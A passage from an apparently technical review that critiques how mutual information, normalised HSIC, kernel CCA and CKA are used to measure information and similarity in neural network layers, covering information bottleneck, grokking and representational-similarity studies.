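A single unit shows the effect. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, let H = tanh(wX), and divide the range of tanh into four equal bins. The unit is deterministic, so the information between X and the bin number is the entropy of the bin number. It is 1.38 nats at w = 1, 0.91 nats at w = 10 and 0.73 nats at w = 100. As the weight grows, nearly all activations fall in the two outer bins and the estimate approaches log 2 = 0.69 nats. The unit is invertible at all these weights, so the exact mutual information between X and H is infinite in each case.

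A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive values over more bins of a given width. Sakamoto and Sato note that researchers who used bins did not observe the compression with ReLU, which most current networks use in some form.

### Replacing bins with kernels

*The HSIC Bottleneck* (Ma, Lewis and Kleijn, 2020) gives several reasons for replacing mutual information with HSIC. Binned estimates of mutual information change with the bin size and become unreliable in many dimensions. For discrete data, mutual information is piecewise constant in the network's weights, so it provides no gradient for training. HSIC needs neither bins nor densities, and its estimate from N samples converges at a rate of N^−½ whatever the dimension of the data.

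This convergence rate is for unnormalised HSIC, but Ma and colleagues use the normalised version in their experiments. Fukumizu and colleagues' error bound for the whitened operator behind the normalised version has an extra factor of ε^−3/2. This factor is about 32 million at ε = 10⁻⁵, the value Sakamoto and Sato use, so the bound guarantees nothing for a batch of a few hundred images.

The kernel width σ also partly plays the role of the bin width, because activations much closer together than σ have almost the same kernel values. Ma and colleagues set σ = 5√d, where d is the number of entries in the vector, choosing the factor 5 because it worked well for training. Sakamoto and Sato used the same width for X and H, and they list *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, by Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), among the earlier studies that used it. Because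 these studies share a width, their agreement is not evidence that their results would hold at other widths.

A width of 5√d is large. If every entry has variance 1, the average squared distance between two random examples is 2d, and the kernel value at that distance is exp(−0.04) = 0.96. Over such a narrow range, the Gaussian kernel behaves much like a linear one, so its eigenvalues are nearly proportional to the variance of the activations.

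Normalised HSIC is sensitive to the scale of a layer's activations. It cannot exceed d_H, the effective number of dimensions of the activations after regularisation. With 128 examples, ε = 10⁻⁵ and units of variance 1, d_H can reach about 123. If every activation is ten times smaller, d_H cannot exceed about 30. The next layer can reverse this scaling, so the upper limit can fall fourfold without any loss of information.

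### The hidden layer and the label

When the label Y has ten classes, the exact normalised HSIC between H and Y is at most 9, so the estimates can be checked against that bound.

Ma and colleagues tracked the value for the last hidden layer while training simple networks by ordinary backpropagation. It rose rapidly early in training, along with training accuracy, for several activation functions and depths, though its final level varied with both. This early rise agrees with the first phase of the information bottleneck account, but any network that learns to classify its training data should show it.

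Wang and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. They wanted classifiers that resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that alter the network's answer. They added terms to the usual cross-entropy loss that penalize dependence between the input X and each hidden layer and reward dependence between each hidden layer and the label. They trained a four-layer LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, and ResNet-18, a deeper network with skip connections, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles.

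The table gives their measurements for the last hidden layer and the test accuracy in percent, with and without an attack that adjusts each image in repeated gradient steps.

| Data | Training objective | X and H | H and label | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 45.29 | 8.73 | 99.23 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy, input penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.38 | 10.00 |
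| MNIST | Cross-entropy, label reward | 56.38 | 9.00 | 99.33 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | Penalty and reward only | 16.45 | 8.65 | 30.08 | 9.47 |
| MNIST | All three terms | 15.68 | 8.89 | 98.90 | 8.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, input penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03 | 10.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, label reward | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalty and reward only | 44.37 | 8.72 | 19.30 | 8.58 |
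| CIFAR-10 | All three terms | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35 | 34.85 |

The paper gives the formula for unnormalised HSIC, but that formula cannot produce values much above 1 with kernels that never exceed 1, such as the Gaussian. The reported numbers must therefore be normalised HSIC, which is consistent with the label column's maximum of 9.00.

The estimate of 4.76 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is too low to be the exact value. The network classifies 95.32% of test images correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the classes, the predicted class and the true label have nine canonical correlations of 0.948, whose squares sum to 8.1. The predicted class is a function of H, so the exact value for H must be at least as large as this sum, which is about 1.7 times the estimate.

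Training with all three terms raises the estimate to 8.30 but leaves the accuracy almost unchanged. Most of this increase cannot be new information about the label, since the exact value was already above 8. More likely, the penalty and reward moved the classes further apart relative to the kernel width, which made the same information easier to detect with a regularised estimate.

A high kernel dependence value does not guarantee an accurate network. When the CIFAR-10 network is trained without cross-entropy, its last hidden layer reaches 8.72, but its accuracy is only 19.30%. The layer separates the classes, but nothing in the objective makes the output units correspond to the right labels.

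The same reasoning casts doubt on a decrease in the label value that Sakamoto and Sato reported in 2024. In the middle layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the normalised HSIC between H and the label fell during training, while the test accuracy did not deteriorate. They explain that the value need not reflect how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes. However, if errors are again spread evenly, the final accuracy of 93.9% implies an exact value of at least about 7.8 at every layer from which the rest of the network computes its answer. A lower measured value at such a layer at the end of training must therefore come from the estimate.

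### The input and the hidden layer

No such check is possible on the encoder side, because the exact value is infinite for a deterministic layer with continuous activations. Every reported number therefore depends on the measurement settings as well as the network.

Wu and colleagues made one of the earliest kernel measurements of this kind, on two convolutional autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code (here 512 units) and then produce an image from it. One reconstructed a video frame, and the other predicted the frame 0.2 seconds ahead. The data were 12,500 frames of 64 by 64 pixels from UCF-50, a collection of videos of 50 kinds of human action. The normalised HSIC they used is CKA, which has no ε. They do not name the kernel or report results for different settings.

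The dependence between the frame and the code fell during training in the reconstructing network but showed no clear fall in the predicting network before that network began to overfit. Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise the action from the code of a single frame. The classifier was right 14% of the time with the reconstructing network's code and 29% with the predicting network's. They speculate that the fall in dependence indicates a less useful representation, contrary to the information bottleneck account. The comparison covers only two networks, trained for different tasks, so it cannot show whether the fall caused the lower accuracy.

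The reconstruction error also kept falling while the measured dependence fell. The decoder was improving too, so the lower error does not prove that the code held more information. But a large loss of information about the frame would normally make reconstruction harder.

Wu and colleagues present their score as a special case of squared-loss mutual information, another name for the chi-squared divergence. They replace the weights that would normally be fitted to the density ratio with constants, and the result equals the score minus 1. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, this result is at most 0, so the score does not estimate the chi-squared divergence, which is never negative.

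Ma and colleagues reported that, in networks with various activation functions and depths, the last hidden layer's dependence on the input dropped rapidly while its dependence on the labels rose. They concluded that a range of networks follow the information bottleneck principle. They described the two changes as happening together, without the initial rise in input information that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

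Sakamoto and Sato tested more architectures in 2024, with mixed results. They compared end-to-end training, in which one loss at the output adjusts all the layers, with layer-wise training, in which each layer has its own loss and receives no gradient from later layers. They used Gaussian kernels on X and H, a linear kernel on the label and ε = 10⁻⁵, and did not vary ε or σ. They averaged the estimates over mini-batches. Because such estimates are biased, they compared each layer only with itself at different times.

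With end-to-end training, the results for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Network | Dependence between X and H | Dependence between H and label |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | Rises in all layers | Rises in all layers |
| ResNet-18 | Falls in the middle layers, falls slightly near the output | Falls in the middle layers, stays high near the output |
| ResNet-50 | Falls mainly in the early layers and in the final block | Falls mainly in the early layers, rises in the final block |
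| VGG11 with batch normalisation | Falls in the middle layers and near the output | Falls in the middle layers, stays high near the output |
| VGG11 without batch normalisation | No compression | No compression |
| Vision transformer, six blocks | No compression | No compression |

Sakamoto and Sato interpret the pattern in the ResNets and the normalised VGG11 as evidence that the middle layers compress, while the final layers keep the information needed to predict the label. When ResNet-18 was trained layer by layer, both values fell in every layer. Sakamoto and Sato argue that end-to-end training performs better because it lets layers take on different roles.

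The two VGG11 networks suggest another explanation. Batch normalisation gives each unit a fixed mean and variance over a batch, then multiplies by a learned scale. When the kernel width depends only on the number of units, a change in this scale directly changes the measured dependence. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that end-to-end training may coordinate the scales of the batch normalisation layers. Ma and colleagues also used batch normalisation. Dividing each layer's activations in saved networks by their overall standard deviation, then recomputing the values, would show how much of the compression is a change of scale.

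Another result from the same study is evidence against compression as the reason for high accuracy. When Sakamoto and Sato trained ResNet-18 end to end with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes others apart, both values fell in all layers and the information bottleneck pattern did not appear. The network still reached a test accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 93.9% with cross-entropy.

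Their best evidence that layer-wise training loses useful information does not involve a kernel. They took a ResNet-50 trained layer by layer, kept the early layers up to the point where a linear classifier stopped improving, and retrained the rest end to end. Accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for a network trained end to end throughout. The early layers had apparently lost some of the information needed for classification, or at least made it hard for the later layers to recover.

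Sakamoto and Sato illustrate how this could happen with points on two circles, where the inner circle is one class and the outer circle is the other. The points of each class cluster on opposite sides. The first layer multiplies the points by a matrix W and is trained with its own linear classifier. Training gradually shrinks the direction that this classifier does not use. When that direction disappears, some points from different classes coincide and no later layer can tell them apart. Until then, W is invertible and the layer has lost no information, although regularisation already lowers the measured dependence, as it did for the layer diag(1, 0.001).

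### Training a network on the measure

Ma and colleagues went further and used normalised HSIC as the training objective, which they call the HSIC bottleneck. Each layer minimises

nHSIC(X, H) − β · nHSIC(H, Y)

on its own, where nHSIC is normalised HSIC and β = 500. No gradient passes between layers, so the method avoids backpropagation.

In a network with five hidden layers of 256 units and ten output units, training often produced outputs in which each class activated a different unit. For MNIST, the digit zero activated unit seven and the digit nine activated unit nine. A Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, so the objective is the same for every assignment of classes to units, and the assignment varied with the initial weights. Reading the class from the output therefore requires one fixed permutation of the units.

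In other experiments, Ma and colleagues added a final layer and trained it with cross-entropy. Early in training, a ResNet with five residual blocks trained this way reached test accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST, 88.3% on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 59.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.4%, 87.6% and 56.5% for backpropagation. The advantage did not hold for a stronger network. When Wang and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer method to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 59.18%, compared with 95.32% for cross-entropy.

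The results are weak evidence that compression helps. With β = 500, raising the label value by 0.002 improves the objective as much as lowering the input value by 1, so it mainly rewards dependence on the label.

To examine how the kernel width σ affects training, Ma and colleagues trained three networks in parallel, with σ set to 1, 5 and 10 times √d, and averaged their representations. The combination outperformed each single width, and they concluded that one width is not enough to capture all the dependencies. The same concern applies to measurements at a single width, but they did not repeat their monitoring of ordinary networks at other widths.

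Pogodin and Latham (2020), in *Kernelized information bottleneck leads to biologically plausible 3-factor Hebbian learning*, object to the input term because it requires a kernel that measures meaningful distances between raw inputs, and with such a kernel there would be little need to train a network. They replace X in this term with H, and simplify HSIC so that a layer can update its weights from pairs of examples. The term then becomes the variance of the kernel value l(h, h′) between the activations of two random examples. They report that the new objective does not significantly change performance. Since the new term does not involve the input, this suggests that the original compression term works largely by limiting how the activations spread out.

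Sakamoto and Sato added a reward for dependence on the input to layer-wise training. With a weight of 0.05 on this reward, measured dependence on both the input and the labels rose in every layer of ResNet-18, but test accuracy fell. In a version that trained the layers one after another, a weight of 0.005 lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 85.1%. They point out that a layer can preserve all the information in its input by copying it, without learning anything useful.

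The robustness results of Wang and colleagues are another test of whether a low input value is beneficial. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with all three terms correctly classified 34.85% of images under attack, compared with 8.57% for cross-entropy alone. But its input value was higher, at 6.07 against 3.45. On MNIST, the penalty lowered the input value from 45.29 to 15.68, but no network in the table exceeded 10% accuracy under attack, about what a network would get by always giving the same answer. When training included attacked images, the full objective raised accuracy under the same attack on MNIST from 89.63% to 94.35%.

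Wang and colleagues also observed the two phases of fitting and compression in ReLU networks trained with their objective. This does not settle the original dispute, because the objective explicitly penalises dependence on the input, so successful optimisation would be expected to reduce that dependence later in training.

To justify the input penalty, they present a theorem that HSIC between X and any hidden layer is at least a constant times the variance of the network's output. The proof assumes that all functions in each RKHS share one upper bound. No RKHS with a nonzero function satisfies this, because every multiple of a function in the space is also in the space. Rescaling a layer gives a counterexample. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, dividing the activations by ever larger factors drives HSIC to zero, while multiplying the outgoing weights by the same factors leaves the output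 unchanged. A network could therefore reduce the penalty without becoming less sensitive to its input.

### Grokking and neural collapse

Some networks fit their training data early but become accurate on new data only much later, which is called grokking. Another late change is neural collapse, in which the activations of each class contract towards the class mean. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) proposes that this contraction accounts for both grokking and the compression phase.

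To keep mutual information finite, they divide the activations by their largest norm and add Gaussian noise of variance s². They then prove that

I(X;H) − I(H;Y) ≤ (within-class variance) / (2s²).

The left-hand side is the information about the input that H contains beyond the label. The result depends on the chosen noise, as in the toy model of Adilova and colleagues, and halving s quadruples the bound.

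According to a further theorem, the training loss becomes small on a time scale of 1/η and the within-class variance on a time scale of 1/(λη), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). When weight decay is weak, collapse therefore comes long after the network fits the training data. The proof requires the first layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples, a condition the main experiment does not meet.

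That experiment used a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 300,000 steps. Sakamoto and Sato multiplied the initial weights by eight to produce grokking, varied the weight decay and averaged over five random seeds. They tracked the within-class variance and two estimates of the redundant information, one from mutual information and one from normalised HSIC with ε = 10⁻⁵. All three fell late in training, but earlier when the weight decay was stronger. The estimate from mutual information lagged slightly at the two strongest settings and sometimes became negative, although the true quantity cannot be negative. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. In a ResNet-18 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, redundant information also fell after the network had fitted the data.

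The normalised HSIC version of redundant information appears to be the normalised HSIC between X and H minus that between H and the label. This subtraction is valid for mutual information but not for the chi-squared divergence. Suppose H consists of two independent fair bits of the input, and the label is the first bit. H has two bits of mutual information with the input and one with the label, so the difference is the one redundant bit. The corresponding chi-squared values are 3 and 1, which differ by 2, but the redundant bit alone has a chi-squared value of 1.

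Normalised HSIC might also fall sooner under stronger weight decay simply because the activations shrink. Multiplying the weights of three layers by eight makes the last hidden layer's activations roughly 512 times larger, and weight decay then shrinks them. At a fixed kernel width, this alone can lower the measured dependence on the input. A width equal to the median distance would cancel the effect, but the paper does not state which kernel or width it used. The within-class variance does not have this problem because Sakamoto and Sato rescale the activations before computing it.

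Even with the scale under control, the step at which compression seems to start depends on ε as well as on the network. A direction within a class that has kernel eigenvalue v contributes v/(v + ε) to the effective dimension of H, so its contribution falls to one half when v reaches ε. If the within-class variance decays exponentially, increasing ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ makes this happen earlier by 4.6 times the period in which the variance falls by a factor of e. Comparing different weight decays at the same ε is still reasonable.

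There is much less evidence on transformers. These papers report normalised HSIC for only one, the six-block vision transformer in the 2024 study, and Sakamoto and Sato caution that its accuracy was too low for a firm conclusion. In 2025 they trained one-layer transformers on MNIST and three text classification tasks, but tracked within-class variance instead of normalised HSIC. On the text tasks, the variance first rose and then fell as the network fitted its training data. In two of the three, the fall coincided with a gradual improvement in test accuracy. None of these studies measured a language model that generates text.

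## Linear canonical correlations and CKA on the same layers

Researchers comparing layers usually try simpler measures before kernel CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) adapt Hotelling's linear method, while CKA normalises HSIC without whitening. Researchers mainly use these measures to compare two sets of activations, such as those of the same layer in two separately trained networks. Kernel CCA can be written in the same form, which shows the effect of whitening.

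### One sum with different weights

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, keep enough of each layer's principal directions, the orthogonal directions along which its activations vary most, to explain 99% of the variance. They then run linear CCA on the activations projected onto these directions and average the correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, instead use a weighted average that gives more weight to canonical functions that account for more of the layer's activity. The weight of correlation i is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the vector of scores of canonical function i over the dataset and zⱼ is the vector of activations of unit j.

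Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks and showed how it relates to the other measures. Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the first layer's centred Gram matrix, and let μⱼ and vⱼ be those of the second layer's. With linear kernels, uᵢ lists the examples' scores along principal direction i, and λᵢ is N times the variance in that direction. The squared inner product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between two such lists of scores. Each measure then has the form

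(1/c) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩².

The table gives the weights aᵢ and bⱼ and the divisor c. Its last two columns show the value of each measure for a pair of layers, each with two principal directions of variance 100 and 1. In one column, the high-variance directions match perfectly and the low-variance directions are uncorrelated. In the other, the reverse is true.

| Measure | aᵢ | bⱼ | c | Large directions match | Small directions match |
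|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | λᵢ | μⱼ | N² | 10,000 | 1 |
| CKA | λᵢ | μⱼ | √(Σλᵢ²) √(Σμⱼ²) | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| CCA, mean square | 1 | 1 | directions in the smaller layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 1 if kept, otherwise 0 | 1 if kept, otherwise 0 | directions kept in the smaller layer | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA, squared version | λᵢ | 1 | Σλᵢ | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Normalised HSIC, ε = 1 | λᵢ/(λᵢ + Nε) | μⱼ/(μⱼ + Nε) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

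Whitening replaces the eigenvalues with ones, so CCA gives both pairs of layers the same score. Normalised HSIC, the sum of squared regularised correlations, lies between CCA and CKA. At ε = 0.01 the two pairs score 1.00 and 0.98, nearly equal, as under CCA. As ε grows, the weights become proportional to the eigenvalues, and Kornblith and colleagues prove that a suitably normalised version tends to CKA. The same formulas hold for nonlinear kernels, except that the principal directions are in the feature space.

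The table uses squared versions of SVCCA and PWCCA because the originals average the correlations themselves, which does not reduce to a sum over pairs of directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the inner products in PWCCA's weights gives the share of the first layer's variance that a linear regression on the second layer explains. The original PWCCA scores in the example are 0.91 and 0.09. SVCCA's result depends on how the 99% truncation threshold is applied. The appendix by Raghu and colleagues applies it to the sum of the singular values, which here are in the ratio 10 to 1, rather than the sum of their squares. That rule keeps both directions, and both scores are 0.5.

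Raghu and colleagues justify the truncation with an example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B and useful features in C. CCA gives A and B the same correlations as A and C, but truncation can remove B's noise if its variance is low. When the noise is strong, truncation can remove the signal instead. In the earlier example with X = (s + n, n) and H = (s + m, m), where CCA recovers the weak signal s, a 95% variance threshold would keep one direction in each of X and H and lower the correlation from 1 to 0.03. CKA for this example is 0.003.

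### Layers during training

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with the final version of every layer. Layers near the input reached their final form first, although the very top layers didn't fit this pattern. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA and found the same bottom-up order in recurrent networks (LSTMs) trained as language models on two text collections. In a deeper LSTM, the pattern changed noticeably when they used the unweighted mean of the correlations, so the evidence depends partly on how the correlations are weighted.

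An intervention by Raghu and colleagues supports the bottom-up account. During training, they froze the layers one after another, starting at the input, and updated only the layers above. This saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images, in curves averaged over ten runs. If the lower layers had still needed to change substantially, freezing them should have lowered accuracy.

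They also tested whether the directions shared by two networks matter for the task. After comparing networks trained from different initial weights, they projected a 512-unit layer onto its top 25 SVCCA directions. Without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with the whole layer. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen units, or with the units that had the largest activations, required far more than 25 units.

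Morcos and colleagues introduced their weights because many canonical correlations between a layer and its final version kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They treated the corresponding directions as noise. In a simulation with 200 units and 2,000 data points, they varied how many dimensions carried a shared signal and filled the rest with weaker, unrelated noise. The unweighted mean fell sharply as the signal occupied fewer dimensions, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA changed little. Weighting by size works when the noise is weak, as it was by design in this simulation.

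### Networks that generalise or memorise

Morcos and colleagues compared generalising with memorising networks by training five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same random permutation of the labels. All ten reached almost zero training loss. In early layers, any two networks were about equally similar, whichever labels they had learned. In later layers, the generalising networks were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the generalising networks.

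Within each group, the networks' outputs agreed closely on the training images because the networks had all fitted the same labels. On test images, only the generalising networks agreed, so the memorising networks had learned different functions that coincided on the training set.

Wider networks also learned more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues scaled all layer widths by factors from 0.25 to 7 and compared random subsets of 128 filters from the last layer to keep the set size constant. Across pairs of networks, test accuracy correlated at −0.96 with PWCCA distance (one minus the similarity). They suggest that this distance could predict test accuracy without a validation set. But width changed both quantities, so the correlation does not show that the distance predicts accuracy among networks of the same width.

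### Transformers with different objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, applied PWCCA to six-layer transformers trained for three tasks: translating English into German, predicting the next word, and recovering words that had been masked or replaced. The models had the same architecture and initial weights, and were trained on the English side of the same 5.8 million sentence pairs. The comparison covered every token (a word or part of a word) in 5,000 sentences, more than 100,000 tokens in total.

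Changing the training objective produced much larger differences than changing the random seed. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model. The change from one layer to the next shrank steadily with depth in the translation model but not in the other two.

Voita and colleagues also used PWCCA to measure how much one token affects the others. They blocked the other tokens from attending to it at one layer, then compared those tokens' representations with and without the block. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-word model. Replacing 10% of input tokens at random during training removed the extreme effect. Because the researchers changed the network's attention directly, this experiment is better evidence of influence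 than similarity between unmodified layers.

They used a different method to measure the amount of information at each layer. They grouped the representations of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token. Information about the input token fell with depth in the next-word model and fell less in the translation model. In the masked-word model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. This recovery is consistent with the rule that later layers cannot gain information about the input, because each representation covers one position and attention brings in information from other positions. A fall in the estimate is ambiguous because clustering, like binning, can discard information that the representation still holds.

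### Matching layers across networks

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture but different initial weights. Each layer in one network should be most similar to the corresponding layer in another, so they recorded how often each measure gave that pair the highest score.

| Measure | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
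| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| HSIC, linear kernel | 22.2 |
| CKA, linear kernel | 99.3 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 |

The networks had nine layers apart from the output, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure at any truncation threshold.

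Differences in layer width offer a partial explanation. If each channel at each image position counts as a separate unit, the first layer, with 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, has 16,384 units. With 50,000 images, the mean squared correlation between two independent layers of that size is about 0.33 by chance, while for narrow layers it is close to zero. A measure that doesn't correct for chance can therefore give a wide layer a higher score than the corresponding layer.

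The transformer results fit this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation encoders with 12 sublayers of equal width, using 75,804 tokens. Every measure did much better than chance. For activations taken directly after the attention or feed-forward operation, PWCCA matched 96.1% of sublayers correctly, CCA's mean squared correlation matched 95.3%, and linear CKA matched 86.0%. CKA's advantage in the convolutional networks therefore does not hold for all networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that SVCCA and CKA both grouped recurrent networks by architecture on three tasks.

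Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should account for the variance along each direction, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions and separately trained networks have similar large principal components. But rescaling a single ReLU unit changes CKA even when the next layer compensates and the network computes the same function. Their argument therefore depends on the scales that training tends to produce.

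### When width reaches the number of samples

The strongest argument against full invariance is a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. Let A and B be N × p matrices of activations, with one row per example, and let Z be any third representation. Suppose a similarity index s is invariant to invertible linear maps, so that s(A, Z) = s(AM, Z) for every invertible p × p matrix M. If A and B both have rank N, then s(A, Z) = s(B, Z).

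To prove this, add p − N rows to A that span the directions orthogonal to its existing rows, which gives an invertible square matrix A′. Extend B to B′ in the same way and set M = A′⁻¹B′. Then M is invertible and AM = B, so the index must give A and B the same score, even if B is pure noise. Centring lowers the largest possible rank to N − 1, and the same conclusion holds for centred matrices of that rank.

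Linear methods avoid the problem when there are more examples than units. Adding examples does not help exact kernel CCA with a Gaussian kernel, because the centred feature vectors of N distinct examples always have rank N − 1. The theorem thus extends the earlier result that all N − 1 sample correlations equal 1. Replacing the largest correlation with a threshold count, a sum of squares or the log formula does not help either, because each of these is also invariant.

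Regularisation removes the invariance that the theorem depends on, so differences between layers reappear. Kornblith and colleagues consider this a drawback for comparing representations, because the meaning of "similarity" then depends on the penalty. They also note that choosing the penalty by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on sample size.

### Calibrating similarity against chance

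The theorem does not apply to CKA, but independent layers can still have a high CKA by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that for independent layers with d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated units of variance 1, the squared covariances between their units in a sample of size N sum to d₁d₂/(N − 1) on average. If both layers are Gaussian and have d units, CKA is then about d/(N + d). This is 0.5 when the width equals the sample size and 0.89 when the width is eight times the sample size. Real layers often concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline.

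The inflation also occurs when the layers are truly related. Gröger and colleagues construct layers whose true CKA is any chosen value between 0 and 1, and prove that the sample CKA tends to 1 as the width grows with N fixed.

Depth is a second source of inflation. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, so two 10-layer networks give 100 chances for an accidental match, and two 50-layer networks give 2,500. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

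To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues use a permutation test. If τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores (with the observed score included), the calibrated score is

max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 after calibration with τ = 0.5. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle applies the same reordering to all layers of one network and recomputes the maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers first and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation.

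Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger's team compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and the similarity score.

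| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear kernel | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the average share of an example's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The share expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width. Calibration barely changed the trend in this measure. A Gaussian CKA with a small bandwidth, which compares distances between nearby examples, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they increasingly have the same examples as neighbours, but the distances between those examples do not become more similar.

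After calibration, all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance at the 5% level, under both CKA and the neighbour measure. The evidence that CKA rises with capability weakened, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA. The calibration assumes that examples are interchangeable, so data with groups, such as several frames from one video, need shuffles that preserve the groups.

### Similarity of two representations, or dependence along one network

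CKA is suited to testing whether two representations arrange the same examples in a similar way, as long as the analyst calibrates it for width and for any search over layers. When examples greatly outnumber units, PWCCA or linear CCA is suited to testing whether one representation is approximately a linear recoding of the other.

The choice between CCA and CKA may matter less in some networks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two ReLU or softplus networks match exactly up to an affine map at two adjacent layers, the units the task uses in the earlier layer match one to one. If every solution to the task needs at least m such units and the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match. For a task that needs 100 units in a layer of 512, this guarantees a match for only about 20% of the layer. In ReLU networks the matching units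 may differ in scale, so CKA can be below 1 even where CCA finds a perfect match.

CKA measures similarity, which is a poor substitute for dependence. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA between the outputs was zero. Yet if both networks are injective, every exact canonical correlation between the outputs is 1 with rich enough kernels. CKA can also be high when one layer lacks information that the other holds. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, two layers that share only the high-variance direction have a CKA of 0.9999. If the label depends only on the first layer's low-variance direction, the second layer may hold no information about the label.

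CKA between the input and a hidden layer has the same limitation. It describes how far the layer has changed the geometry of the data, so the earlier layer diag(1, 0.001) has a linear CKA of 0.71 with its input, the same as a layer that deletes the second input. Exact CCA scores diag(1, 0.001) as a perfect copy because it describes what a later layer could recover linearly without noise.

Linear CCA can measure the dependence between each layer of a network and an output. Raghu and colleagues correlated the layers of an ImageNet ResNet with its output scores for five classes. The correlation with the fire engine score rose at earlier layers than the correlations with four dog breeds, and visually similar breeds had nearly identical curves. A low value at an early layer may only mean that the information is not yet linearly accessible. Kernel CCA with true labels and held-out examples can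 also detect nonlinear dependence, so the decoder side is where it adds most to the simpler measures.

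## What a correlation spectrum cannot say about mechanism

Kernel CCA is computed from samples of X, H and Y recorded while the network runs normally. These samples show which activations accompany which outputs. A claim about mechanism concerns what the output would be if the activations were changed, and two networks can agree on every sample but respond differently to such a change.

### From present to used

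Suppose a layer's representation is H = (A, B), where A and B both have variance 1, and the network outputs A, so B has no effect on the output. The encoder side shows that the layer holds both A and B. If A and B are independent, the decoder side correctly gives B no weight.

Suppose A and B have correlation r over the dataset. With linear kernels and exact whitening, B still gets no weight as long as r is strictly between −1 and 1. With regularisation, the weights on A and B are instead proportional to 1 + ε − r² and εr. At ε = 0.01, the weight on B is 33% of the weight on A when r = 0.99, and 83% when r = 0.999. If A and B coincide on the data, the regularised weights are equal, but exact whitening has no unique answer because any two weights with the same sum give the same scores.

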